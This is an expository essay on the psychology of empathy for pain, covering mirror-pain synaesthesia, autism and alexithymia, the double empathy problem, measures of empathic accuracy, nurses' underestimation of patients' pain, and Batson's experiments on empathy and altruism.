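People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone else being touched, and those with mirror-pain synaesthesia feel pain in their own bodies when they see someone in pain. *Pain sensation evoked by observing injury in others* (Osborn and Derbyshire, 2009; summarised on the IASP website) describes a study in which a large group of ordinary volunteers viewed images and clips of injuries, and some reported feeling pain. Emotional and sensory brain regions associated with pain responded in those volunteers but showed little activity in the others.

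If shared feeling improves understanding, people with mirror sensations should understand others better than most, but the evidence is mixed. *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which they were better at recognising subtle facial expressions and described themselves as more empathic. They did no better on two tests of theory of mind, one in which people choose a word for the expression in a pair of eyes and another in which they answer questions about the thoughts and feelings of characters in a film. They also rated their own social skills lower.

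Ioumpa and colleagues conclude that the advantage is limited to the affective side of empathy. This division is not very sharp, because the eyes test also requires people to recognise expressions. A person may also read faces well because she attends to them closely, and her sensations may result from that attention. None of these tests compares an observer's estimate of pain with what the sufferer reports.

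Their own experiment, which dealt more directly with pain, compared 13 women who reported mirror-pain experiences with 18 who did not. Each watched videos of a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks or blows from a belt, and could give up some of six credits to make the next shock or blow milder. On average, the synaesthetes gave 3.32 credits and the others 1.94. The synaesthetes' donations also rose more steeply with the woman's pain.

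A steeper increase could reflect either a finer sense of how much she hurt or greater generosity. Suppose two observers both judge correctly that one blow rates 2 out of 10 for pain and another 6. If one gives half a credit per point of pain and the other a quarter, the first gives 1 and 3 credits and the second 0.5 and 1.5. The first observer's gifts rise twice as steeply, although both understand the pain equally well.

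The experiment also provides little evidence that feeling the pain in a particular part of the body explained the difference in giving. Ioumpa and colleagues had expected the synaesthetes to differ most from the other women when the video showed only the struck hand, since this should make them feel something in their own hand. But the gap in giving was about the same when the video showed only the face. Activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex did track the synaesthetes' gifts more closely in the hand videos, but their brains did not respond more strongly than the other women's to the videos themselves. The researchers also interpreted their data as evidence that the groups did not differ on the signatures for felt and seen pain, but none of those comparisons met their own standard for such evidence, a Bayes factor below one third.

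Another weakness is that the researchers identified synaesthetes with a yes-or-no question at the end of the experiment, when a woman who had just given away most of her credits might be more willing to say that she feels other people's pain. When they sorted participants with a detailed questionnaire instead, the difference in giving between the groups fell from 1.72 standard deviations to 0.68 for faces and from 1.43 to 0.74 for hands, and the Bayesian evidence for it became weak.

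Lamm and colleagues' invented patients would make a better test of understanding. A synaesthete who felt a jab in her own hand when she saw one of them get a painless injection would have to discount a stronger misleading feeling than other observers do. If she still judged the patients' pain as accurately as anyone else, she would be relying on what she knew about them rather than what she felt.

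## Autism, alexithymia and the separation of knowing from sharing

A woman breaks her wrist at work. One colleague cannot tell from her face that she is in pain, but he is upset as soon as someone tells him. Another sees at once how badly it hurts but feels very little. If one group of people resembled the first colleague and another group resembled the second, that would be evidence that working out what someone feels (cognitive empathy) and sharing the feeling (affective empathy) are separate abilities. Psychologists call such a pair of findings a double dissociation.

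Researchers look for two groups with opposite patterns of results because one group alone proves little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a single ability to empathise, and that passing a test of inferring feelings requires 40 points of it while passing a test of sharing them requires 70. A group with 50 points would pass the inference test and fail the sharing test, so its members would seem to know without sharing even if only one ability existed. But no number of points would let a group pass the sharing test and fail the inference test. If researchers find a group that does so on the same two tests, a single ability cannot explain both groups' results.

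The unmoved colleague would be a counterexample to the claim that understanding always requires feeling, but only if he shares none of the pain. The upset colleague mainly helps to rule out the possibility that sharing is just a harder test than understanding.

Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. Researchers have often described autistic people as sharing others' feelings but having difficulty understanding them, and people with psychopathy as showing the reverse pattern. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* gives a version of this contrast. The account of autism has turned out to be complicated, partly because many autistic people also have alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions.

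### Measuring alexithymia

A person with alexithymia might know that she is feeling an emotion but not whether it is sadness, anger or fear. *Mixed emotions* (Bird and Cook, 2013), which gives this example, stresses that alexithymia and autism are independent. Many autistic people do not have alexithymia, and many people with severe alexithymia are not autistic.

Most studies measure alexithymia with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale. The items cover difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them, and a habit of attending to outside events rather than inner experience. People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5, so totals run from 20 to 100, and a score of 61 or more counts as high.

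The scale has an obvious weakness because it relies on people who have trouble knowing their feelings to report them. Huggins, Donnan and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, add that scores rise with depression and fluctuate with general mental health, so the scale may partly measure distress. Many autistic people have mental health conditions, which could inflate their scores. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, found only one study that adjusted for anxiety and depression. In that study, the difference between autistic and non-autistic people shrank but remained after the adjustment. They also cite an experiment in which questionnaire scores agreed well with a measure based on skin conductance, which is some evidence that the scale measures more than people's opinions of themselves. Most of this research has involved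 autistic people with average or high IQs and no language difficulties.

Huggins and colleagues' meta-analysis gives the best estimate of how common high alexithymia is. In the 18 studies that reported it, 204 of 497 autistic people (41.0%) reached the cut-off, compared with 25 of 508 non-autistic people (4.9%). The more familiar figure of about 50% comes from Kinnaird and colleagues, who pooled nine studies. *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations*, a 2026 review, still uses that figure.

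The proportion of autistic people with alexithymia depends heavily on who takes part. *Alexithymia in autism* reports 29.1% in a later sample, with 47.3% of women and girls and 21.0% of men and boys above the cut-off. *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* cites estimates of 55.7% to 66.2% among adults at specialist clinics. The difference between autistic and non-autistic people may also be somewhat exaggerated, because Huggins and colleagues required healthy comparison groups, which may have lower rates than the general population. Bird and Cook put the general population rate at about 10%.

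Huggins and colleagues found no difference in emotional self-awareness between autistic and non-autistic children aged 12 or under, but a gap appeared in adolescence and widened with age. They suggest that the difficulty may develop alongside the social and mental health problems that many autistic teenagers face, rather than being inherent in autism. The conclusion is tentative because only seven of their 47 studies examined children.

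### Whose insula responds less

If alexithymia weakens people's responses to others' feelings, researchers who compare autistic and non-autistic people without measuring it could easily attribute its effects to autism. In *Levels of emotional awareness and autism*, Silani, Bird and colleagues (2008) scanned people from both groups while they judged their own reactions to emotional pictures. Activity in the anterior insula was lower in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic. Autistic people without alexithymia showed normal activity. But the task tested participants' awareness of their own feelings, and the researchers measured empathy only with a questionnaire.

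The same laboratory then tested responses to another person's pain. Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia*, recruited 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic men with similar ages, IQs and alexithymia scores. The procedure followed the couples experiment, except that the companion could also be a relative or friend. A coloured arrow showed each man who would get the next shock and whether it would hurt. He could see his companion's hand but not the face, so looking at faces less or reading them differently did not put anyone at a disadvantage.

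Men with higher alexithymia had weaker responses in the left anterior insula to their companion's pain. The correlation was −0.51 in the autistic group and −0.54 in the comparison group, so alexithymia accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in each. Once the researchers controlled for alexithymia, the two groups' responses did not differ. The insula response was also not related to how pronounced a man's autistic behaviour was on a standard assessment.

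The study found no difference between the groups, but with 18 people in each, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly a full standard deviation, and could have missed a smaller one. The correlations are also uncertain. With 18 people, a measured correlation of −0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.79. Matching the groups on alexithymia also made both unrepresentative. Bird and colleagues expect autistic people in ordinary samples to show a weaker insula response on average, because alexithymia is more common among them.

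The men also rated how unpleasant each shock was. Those with high alexithymia rated their companions' pain much as the others did (the correlations were −0.06 and 0.15), although their insulas had responded less. Bird and colleagues speculate that these men followed a rule about what they were supposed to say. Another possibility is that they found the shocks just as unpleasant and that the insula response is a poor measure of unpleasantness. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, they provide little evidence about inference, because the arrow had already shown every man that his companion was about to be hurt. In the case of the upset colleague, too, the distress had to be pointed out. An experiment that tells participants about the pain can show that autistic people share pain they know about, but not how readily they would have noticed it themselves.

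### The alexithymia hypothesis

Bird and Cook generalised from these results to propose the alexithymia hypothesis, that the emotional difficulties of some autistic people come from co-occurring alexithymia and not from autism itself. If so, non-autistic people with alexithymia should have the same difficulties, and autistic people without it should not.

Three experiments on recognising emotion suggest that alexithymia accounts for difficulties associated with autism. In one, people labelled faces that a computer had blended from two expressions, such as disgust and anger. Those with severe alexithymia could tell the expressions apart but did not label them consistently. How autistic they were made no difference once the researchers had taken alexithymia into account. In another, people identified the emotion in voices. The autistic group was less accurate, but accuracy was closely related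 to alexithymia (the correlations exceeded 0.60), which seemed to explain the group difference that remained after allowing for how well people processed the sounds. In the third, people chose words for the emotion in pieces of music. Autistic participants chose fewer words, and alexithymia again accounted for the difference.

People who struggle to identify their own emotions also struggle to identify other people's, and the experiment with blended faces suggests that this is because they are unsure which states words like "disgust" and "anger" refer to. Someone with this uncertainty will mislabel both emotions in herself and in others, even if she feels them strongly. The results seem to support simulation accounts, especially the idea of mirroring, but a theory account also predicts this pattern, because it holds that people apply the same general knowledge about emotions to everyone,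 perhaps including themselves.

Alexithymia may also affect judgements of pain. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* describes a study in which people with high alexithymia attributed less pain to the faces they saw. They were not necessarily less accurate, since other observers might have overestimated the pain. Still, people with alexithymia are poor stand-ins for the colleague who knows exactly how much the wrist hurts and feels nothing, because they may attribute less pain as well as share less of it.

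Later tests of the hypothesis have given mixed results. *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia* reports two studies in which both autistic traits and alexithymia went with low empathy, but autistic traits were the stronger predictor. The main analysis combined cognitive and affective empathy into a single score, which would hide any tendency for alexithymia to affect one more than the other. The review *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* cites evidence of such a tendency from Mul and colleagues, who found that alexithymia contributed to the difference between autistic and non-autistic people in affective empathy but not in cognitive empathy. It mentions further imaging work by Lassalle and colleagues, in which brain responses to others' pain were weaker in people with more alexithymia.

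The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis better if it is limited to sharing emotions. Alexithymia probably explains much of why some autistic people respond less to others' emotions. It has not been shown to explain why autistic people often score lower on tests of working out what others think and feel, and Bird and Cook regard theory of mind as separate. But they also want to explain how people recognise emotions, which is a kind of working out, so the boundary between sharing and working out is hard to draw.

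### Knowing and sharing in the same people

To find out whether autistic people differ in knowing what others feel, in sharing those feelings, or in both, researchers have to measure cognitive and affective empathy in the same participants. *Empathy and Autism* did this with a questionnaire, the Perth Empathy Scale, and reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples. Autistic people rated themselves lower on cognitive empathy (−1.08), sharing pleasant emotions (−1.03) and, by a smaller margin, sharing unpleasant ones (−0.51).

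The two groups' scores overlap a lot. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 14% of autistic people would rate themselves above the non-autistic average for cognitive empathy, and about 31% would for sharing unpleasant emotions. The 31% figure is probably an underestimate, because scores for sharing varied more among autistic participants than among non-autistic ones. Some autistic people may share others' distress unusually strongly.

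A performance test produced a different pattern from the questionnaire. *Affective and cognitive empathy in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* used the Multifaceted Empathy Test, which measures how well people identify emotions and how much they respond to them. The autistic teenagers had a standardised cognitive empathy score of −0.72 for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, while the comparison group scored 0.78 and 0.88. The autistic group also shared unpleasant emotions less (−0.69 against 0.69), but the groups did not differ reliably in sharing pleasant ones (−0.18 against 0.09). The questionnaire had found the smallest difference for unpleasant emotions, so the two studies disagree about the emotions that matter for pain.

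Other evidence that the two abilities are separate is weaker. *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents* compared autistic teenagers, teenagers with behavioural difficulties and a control group. The three groups differed significantly in self-reported cognitive empathy but not in affective empathy. However, the difference between the two measures was small, as group membership explained 9% of the variation in cognitive empathy and 6% in affective empathy. In follow-up comparisons, the teenagers with behavioural difficulties scored reliably below the controls, but the autistic teenagers did not.

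*Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* found no separation between knowing and sharing. Thirty-four autistic and 33 non-autistic people read short descriptions of emotional situations. They rated how they would feel in each situation, how a friend or stranger would feel, and how they would feel about that person being in it. The autistic group scored lower on both cognitive and affective empathy, and also reported weaker reactions when they imagined the situation happening to themselves. Those weaker reactions statistically accounted for part of the difference in both kinds of empathy. A simulationist would expect this, since someone who predicts other people's feelings from her own will underestimate them if hers are milder. But the researchers scored the answers against the average person's ratings, so an autistic participant who correctly predicted how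 an autistic friend would feel could have lost marks.

Studies of pain give less reason to think that autistic people share others' pain weakly. *The Current View on the Paradox of Pain in Autism Spectrum Disorders* calls the findings contradictory, but describes a study in which pictures of injured hands activated the insula, cingulate and somatosensory cortex in both autistic and non-autistic people. Both groups' pupils also widened to the same degree, which suggests similar arousal. However, Bird and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic people showed less of the usual change in signals from the brain to the muscles when they saw someone else being hurt. If that response is mainly self-protective, a weaker one would not mean that a person does not care or is not upset.

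Someone with a low empathy score can still react strongly to another person's pain. Some autistic people report more empathic distress than others do, and alexithymia may play a part. Butera and colleagues found that it contributed to both empathic distress and compassion over and above an autism diagnosis. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* also examines alexithymia's connection to distress. A man who feels a surge of something when his colleague breaks her wrist, but can't tell whether it is pity, fear or nausea, may find it harder to calm down and may walk out. His colleagues could easily mistake his leaving for indifference. It remains unclear how much higher such distress is among autistic people on average.

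On average, autistic people score lower on tests of inferring feelings, and many share others' feelings as much as anyone. But some studies find lower scores for both, and autistic people vary widely. Autism is therefore not a clear case of impaired inference with intact sharing, which would be one half of a double dissociation. The variation among autistic people is more informative than the averages, because a theory that inference simply consists of sharing can't easily explain why someone would be much better at one than the other.

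### Misunderstanding in both directions

Another problem with most tests of cognitive empathy is that they ask autistic people to interpret non-autistic people and rarely ask the reverse. Damian Milton proposed that both groups contribute to failures of understanding between them, and called this the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes his description of it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)", which becomes more likely as people's dispositions and experience of the world diverge. If autistic people are in the minority, it is easy to attribute the breakdown to them.

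*Do you feel me?* reports that Milton based his idea on his own experience and a small amount of qualitative evidence. Experiments have since supported part of it. Non-autistic people recognise fewer of autistic people's facial expressions and struggle to identify their mental states. *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* reports that they also overestimate how helpful they are when communicating with autistic people. So non-autistic people also misread minds that differ from their own.

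It is less certain that autistic people understand one another better. In one experiment, people passed information along a chain. Chains made up entirely of autistic or entirely of non-autistic people preserved it more accurately than mixed chains, and people in mixed chains felt less rapport. But matched pairs have not done better in every test. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which autistic observers were just as poor as non-autistic ones at recognising autistic people's expressions in photographs.

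Much of the evidence concerns rapport, which also differs from understanding. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that non-autistic pairs get on better when they look at each other and give frequent signs of listening, while autistic pairs get on better with less of both. Two people could enjoy each other's company and still misjudge each other's feelings. Outsiders' impressions are even harder to interpret. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students videos of pairs getting to know each other. The students tended to rate the non-autistic pairs most favourably. If only the match between partners mattered, autistic pairs should have done equally well. But because the students were themselves non-autistic, they may have marked down a style of conversation that worked well for the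 people having it.

Simulation accounts predict that people understand similar others somewhat better, because an observer who uses her own mind as a model will do better with minds that resemble it. Theory accounts can predict the same advantage from familiarity, since most people learn what pain and fear look like from non-autistic faces. Testing non-autistic people who have lived with an autistic relative for years could help separate the two accounts. If they read pain well in autistic people outside the family, but share it no more than people without that experience do, learned knowledge would be the better explanation. Such knowledge would also be useful in hospitals, where a nurse who responds strongly to other people's suffering may still underestimate an autistic patient's pain because his face does not show it as she has learned to expect.

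## Whether sharing a feeling makes judgements of it more accurate

To find out whether shared feeling makes people better judges of pain, researchers need to know how much the sufferer hurts, and the best evidence is usually the sufferer's own report. Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's judgements match that report. In a typical task, someone talks on camera about an upsetting event, then watches the recording and turns a dial to show how good or bad they felt at each moment. An observer watches the same recording and does the same for how the speaker seems to feel. The researchers then compare the two sets of ratings. This method assumes that the speaker reports honestly. If speakers play down their distress, a perceptive observer will seem inaccurate.

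### Two kinds of error

Suppose a man with a burned arm rates his pain five times during a dressing change, and two nurses rate it at the same moments.

| | Ratings out of 10 | Mean | Correlation with the patient | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2, 4, 6, 8, 5 | 5 | | |
| First nurse | 1, 2, 3, 4, 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 7.25 |
| Second nurse | 5, 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5 | −0.32 | 5.2 |

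Two nurses can rate the same man's pain and make different errors. The first follows every rise and fall but puts the pain at half its true level. Her tracking is perfect, and her bias, which is her mean rating minus his, is −2.5. The second has no bias, but she gives her lowest rating when his pain is worst.

Subtracting each person's mean from their ratings leaves −3, −1, 1, 3 and 0 for the patient and 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0 for the nurse. The products of each pair add up to −2. The squares add up to 20 for the patient and 2 for the nurse, so her correlation is −2/√(20 × 2), or about −0.32.

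A single error score can hide these differences. The second nurse has a smaller average squared error than the first, and a third who wrote down 5 every time without looking at the patient would have a smaller one than either, at 4. Yet the first nurse's mistakes are the easiest to correct, because doubling her ratings gives the patient's exactly. She would know when to pause but might ask for too little analgesia, while the second nurse might ask for about the right amount but pause at the wrong time.

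Most experiments in which observers use a dial to rate another person's feeling score only the correlation between their ratings and the person's own. An observer could therefore get a perfect score while consistently underestimating the feeling. These experiments can show whether sharing a feeling helps an observer follow its rises and falls, but not whether it stops her from underestimating it.

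### Bodies in step

Levenson and Ruef (1992), in *Empathy: A Physiological Substrate*, asked 31 people to watch 15-minute conversations between spouses and rate how one of the spouses felt. They compared the observers' bodily responses, such as heart rate and sweating, with those of the spouse during the original conversation. Observers judged negative emotion most accurately when their bodily responses most closely matched the spouse's. Accuracy about positive emotion was unrelated to this matching, but was higher when the observer's cardiovascular arousal was low.

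The result for negative emotion is what we would expect if observers use their own arousal to judge what someone else feels. But an observer might also recognise that a wife is upset first and then become tense.

In *I feel you*, Zerwas, Springstein and colleagues (2021) ran a similar study with 48 pairs of female friends. Each woman had two minutes to prepare a speech about her qualifications for an invented job, and believed expert judges would see the recording. She later watched her own speech and rated how she had felt, then watched her friend's and rated how the friend had felt. On average, a woman's ratings of her friend correlated at 0.34 with the friend's own ratings.

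This time, women whose physiological readings rose and fell with their friends' were no more accurate than the others. The researchers also compared each woman's readings with those of a randomly chosen participant whose speech she had not watched. For skin conductance, which rises with sweating, the average correlation was 0.64 with the friend and 0.58 with the random participant. Two people's readings can therefore rise and fall together when neither person is responding to the other, perhaps because people's arousal tends to follow a similar course in the same situation.

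Zerwas and colleagues found that women judged a friend's feelings more accurately when their own bodily arousal rose and fell with the feelings the friend reported. This held for all four bodily measures, although two results became borderline after the researchers allowed for chance matches. The finding suggests that an observer's bodily responses can be linked to understanding another person without copying that person's bodily responses.

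Zerwas and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the connection is unclear. A woman may feel alarmed because she has seen her friend forget what she was saying. The observer had also just given the same kind of speech and rated her own feelings during it, so she could have relied on her memory of which parts were hard. To find out whether arousal helps, researchers would have to change the observer's arousal and see whether her accuracy changed too.

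### People who say they share others' feelings

If sharing feelings improved accuracy, one might expect people who say they often do it to judge feelings more accurately. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008), in *It Takes Two*, argued that this depends on whom they are watching. They filmed people talking about the best and worst events of their lives, and showed each of 33 observers 20 clips from a pool of 11 speakers. The speakers had rated how visibly they show emotion, and the observers rated how much they tend to share other people's emotions.

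Zaki and colleagues also removed the part of each rating that could be predicted from the one before, because two series that both drift upwards will correlate even if the observer notices nothing. The average correlation was still 0.47, though it ranged from −0.82 to 0.99 across individual clips. Observers' empathy scores were almost unrelated to their accuracy (0.04). The speakers' expressiveness was more strongly related to accuracy (0.21), and observers' empathy predicted accuracy only when the speaker was expressive.

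High empathy scores may have helped most with expressive speakers because an observer can share only what a speaker shows. Another possible explanation is that people with high scores watch faces more closely, which would also help most with expressive speakers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured how much observers usually share feelings, not what they felt as they watched. It also had only 11 speakers, so the effect of expressiveness may be partly due to other differences between them.

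For the least expressive quarter of speakers, observers still averaged a correlation of 0.34, and the more empathic observers had no advantage. They must have followed those speakers' feelings in some other way, likely through words. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, gave observers only the picture, only the sound, or both, and concluded that what speakers said was especially important. If the same is true of pain, a nurse who readily shares feelings may have no advantage in judging the pain of a patient who keeps his face still, but she can learn about it from what he says.

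Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants. People's ratings of their own ability to understand others explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores on tests of that ability, a correlation of about 0.1. If ratings and test scores both follow bell curves, someone who rates herself above average has about a 53% chance of scoring above average on the test. People's ratings of how much they share others' feelings did not predict test scores significantly better or worse than their ratings of understanding did.

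This means that a nurse's description of herself as highly empathic is hardly evidence that she judges pain well. Sharing feelings may still help people understand them, because people may be poor judges of how empathic they are, and many of the tests may have little to do with real suffering.

### Imagining, asking and being there

Experimenters can tell people to put themselves in someone else's place, which avoids relying on what people say about themselves. In Eyal, Steffel and Epley's *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), about 68% of the 336 people surveyed expected this to make judgements more accurate. The researchers then tested this in 25 experiments.

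In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotion in a face, a posture or a pair of eyes, or by trying to spot fake smiles and lies. Those who imagined being the other person did slightly worse than those who had no special instructions (*d* = −0.26, 95% confidence interval −0.40 to −0.12). The harm was inconsistent across experiments, so it is safer to conclude that imagining did not help than that it made people worse.

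In some experiments, participants were told to come closer to sharing a feeling by empathising with the person in each photograph, copying the facial expressions, or consulting their own feelings. None of these instructions improved accuracy, and consulting one's own feelings reduced it in the only experiment where this was tested. This is weak evidence against the claim that sharing a feeling makes people more accurate, because the faces were posed, and somebody posing fear may feel no fear for an observer to share. Telling participants to empathise may also increase their effort more than their feeling.

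The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, while others spent the time asking their partner about the statements.

| Strategy | Average error on a 7-point scale | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right out of 20 |
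|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the predictor thought best | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.90 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 3.95 |
| Asking about every statement | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.60 |

Predictors who could ask about only half the statements improved only on that half. Predictors were about equally confident whichever strategy they used, so they could not tell how much asking had helped. On average they thought they had got nearly 14 statements exactly right, but the actual number was about six.

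Eyal and colleagues tested this on opinions, which are probably steadier than pain. A patient who rates his pain at 2 before a dressing change may rate it at 8 when the gauze comes off, so a nurse would have to keep asking. She can't ask a baby or a heavily sedated adult.

Other experiments have found that sharing someone's situation does help. In Zhou, Majka and Epley's *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (2017), people predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. They could watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures themselves. They were substantially more accurate when they looked at the pictures, though they underestimated how much this helped. Zhou, Majka and Epley call this approach simulation, because the predictors could use their own reactions as a guide.

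An observer who looks at a picture of a snarling dog also learns what frightened the stranger, so she can predict fear whether or not she feels any. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for the value of finding out what happened to a person than for the value of feeling what they feel. Looking at the pictures also worked because people tend to react alike to them. Observers who relied on their own reactions would have been wrong in the experiment with invented patients, who were hurt by a cotton bud but not by a needle.

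The same problem arises outside the laboratory whenever a person's face suggests one feeling and their situation suggests another. Zaki and Ochsner (2013), in *Neural sources of empathy*, give the example of a man crying because he has just won an Olympic gold medal. An observer who came to share the misery his face seemed to show would misjudge him unless she also knew about the medal.

### Why carers may rate pain too low

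The evidence on nurses shows both bias and weak tracking. Nurses give fewer high pain scores than their patients do, a bias that adding a point or two to every score might remove. But the correlation between nurses' and patients' ratings is only 0.38, and adding the same amount to every score would not change it.

That figure is not comparable with the correlations from the dial experiments, however, because it measures how well nurses can tell which patients hurt most, while the dial experiments measure how well observers can tell when one person feels worst. Patients use the scale differently, so one patient's 4 may be another's 7. This lowers a correlation across patients but not one within a single patient. A nurse could therefore track each patient's pain quite well through a dressing change and still rank the patients badly against one another.

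Repeated exposure to pain might bias carers who judge it by their own reactions. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, describe an experiment by Campbell and colleagues in which people heard the same joke several times. The listeners became worse at predicting how funny others would find it, because they did not allow for how much their own reactions had faded. By the same reasoning, a nurse who has changed hundreds of dressings may react less to patients' pain and so underestimate it.

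This extrapolates from jokes to burns, and experience should also have benefits. A nurse who has done five hundred dressing changes has learned which movements hurt and how different patients show it. If she judges mainly from that knowledge, long practice should help her track changes in pain without lowering her ratings, but if she relies mainly on her own reaction, her ratings should fall as it fades. She could also rely on both and end up like the first nurse in the example, who knew exactly when the pain was worst but underestimated it by half.

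A faded reaction would be a problem only for carers who rely on it. The acupuncturists whose brains responded weakly to needles may still judge pain accurately if they go by what their patients tell them.

### One's own pain, now and in the past

An observer's present state could distort her judgement in a similar way. People tend to underestimate the influence of a strong feeling when they are not having it, a tendency psychologists call the "hot-cold empathy gap". Dieters who are not hungry, for example, underestimate how much hunger will affect what they eat. Ruttan and colleagues note that researchers have also found such gaps for fear, fatigue and pain.

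The usual explanation is that people remember feelings badly. A woman who broke her wrist ten years ago may know that it was agony without being able to recall the feeling, and so, when she is comfortable, underestimate what such pain does to a person. If this explanation is right, having once felt pain gives her less help in understanding it than the philosophical argument about Mary suggests, because she may have lost much of her ability to imagine it.

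Being in pain would not necessarily make a nurse a better judge of a patient's pain. Suppose a headache leads each of the two nurses to add 2.5 to every rating. The first nurse's average squared error falls from 7.25 to 1, because her ratings were on average 2.5 too low. The second nurse's rises from 5.2 to 11.45, because her average was already right. The correlation between each nurse's ratings and the patient's pain stays the same, since a steady headache does not vary with that pain. Real shifts may be less regular, since people's estimates of another's pain did not always change with their own in the painkiller experiments. Vicarious feeling could improve judgements more than a headache does, but only if it rises and falls with the patient's pain.

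It is also uncertain whether people who have had a particular pain judge it better than people who have not. The results from patients who have never felt pain suggest that some experience of it may help, but they don't show that someone who has had a kidney stone will judge the pain of another person's kidney stone more accurately than someone who has only had toothache. Much of the research on shared experience measures sympathy rather than accuracy. Ruttan and colleagues cite a study in which people who had had acne when they were younger felt more compassion for an adolescent with acne, and another in which people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused.

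Their own five studies found an exception. In one, they approached people at a polar plunge, a March event near Chicago where participants jump into icy water. Some read a story before they jumped and others within a week afterwards. In the story, a man called Pat badly wants to take the plunge but goes home because he can't bear the cold while he waits. Those who had already jumped judged him more harshly than those who had not.

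With 54 participants, this is modest evidence. Nerves may also have made the people still waiting to jump unusually kind to Pat. The other studies help with this problem. In one, Ruttan and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge someone who had done badly on a tiring exam before, during or after taking it themselves. Those who had finished were harsher than both those who had not started and those who were partway through.

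Another study found a likely reason. People who have got through an ordeal think of it as easier to overcome, and they remember getting through it more clearly than they remember how it felt. But they were harsher only towards some people. According to Quartz's *The science of empathy*, 323 people read about a bullied teenager who either coped well or lashed out violently. Participants who had been bullied felt more compassion than others for the teenager who coped, and the least for the one who lashed out.

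These studies measured compassion, contempt and willingness to help, but did not compare anyone's judgement with how much the other person was suffering. The people who had jumped might have understood better than anyone how cold Pat was and still thought he should have put up with it. Harshness is evidence of inaccuracy only if it comes from underestimating the distress, as the explanation about memory implies.

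If the pattern extends to pain, a nurse who once had her own burns dressed might feel warmly towards a patient who grits his teeth, and less warmly towards one who begs her to stop. The second patient would probably not expect this. In the last of the five studies, Ruttan and colleagues found that people tended to think someone who had been through an ordeal would be kindest to a person who had failed to endure it.

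## Experiments on who helps and who walks away

A person can judge another's pain correctly and still do nothing. If she helps, she may want the other person's pain to stop, or she may only want to stop feeling bad herself. The difference matters for the claim that feeling another's pain gives people a motive to help, because someone who wants only her own relief can often get it by leaving. Many Western thinkers have held that people always help for their own sake. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes the seventeenth-century French writer La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even the most disinterested love was a kind of bargain.

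Batson has spent decades testing the opposite view, that compassion makes people want to help for the other person's sake. He calls this the empathy-altruism hypothesis, using "empathy" to mean compassion. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is another's welfare, and egoism as motivation whose ultimate goal is one's own. An altruist may enjoy having helped, as long as enjoyment was not her ultimate goal. Experimenters can find out which goal a person has by letting her reach one without the other and seeing what she does.

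### Elaine and the shocks

In experiments published in 1981, Batson's team had students watch another student, Elaine, receive electric shocks on what they took to be live television. She reacted badly and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her afraid of shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew that if they refused, they could leave after the second of ten trials, while the others expected to watch all ten.

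If a student mainly feels distress, she should help less when she can easily leave, since leaving also ends her distress. If she mainly feels compassion, the prediction depends on her motive. An egoist who wants to get rid of an unpleasant feeling should also leave when it is easy, while an altruist should help either way, because leaving doesn't help Elaine.

In the first experiment, the team varied compassion by making Elaine's interests and values seem similar to the student's own or different from them. In the second, the students took an inert pill that supposedly caused either warmth or uneasiness. Students who attributed their warmth to the pill should have thought that their own response to Elaine was mostly distress, while those who attributed their uneasiness to it should have thought that their response was mostly compassion. The table gives the share of students who offered to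 take Elaine's place.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: Elaine unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| First experiment: Elaine like the student | 91% | 82% |
| Second experiment: mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second experiment: mainly compassion | 83% | 58% |

Each group had only 11 or 12 students, so some of these differences are statistically weak. An exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.08 for the drop in helping from 64% to 18% and *p* ≈ 0.10 for the drop from 75% to 33%. The evidence is stronger for the most important comparison, between students who were expected to feel compassion and the others when leaving was easy. The first group helped far more often in both experiments (*p* ≈ 0.002 and 0.04).

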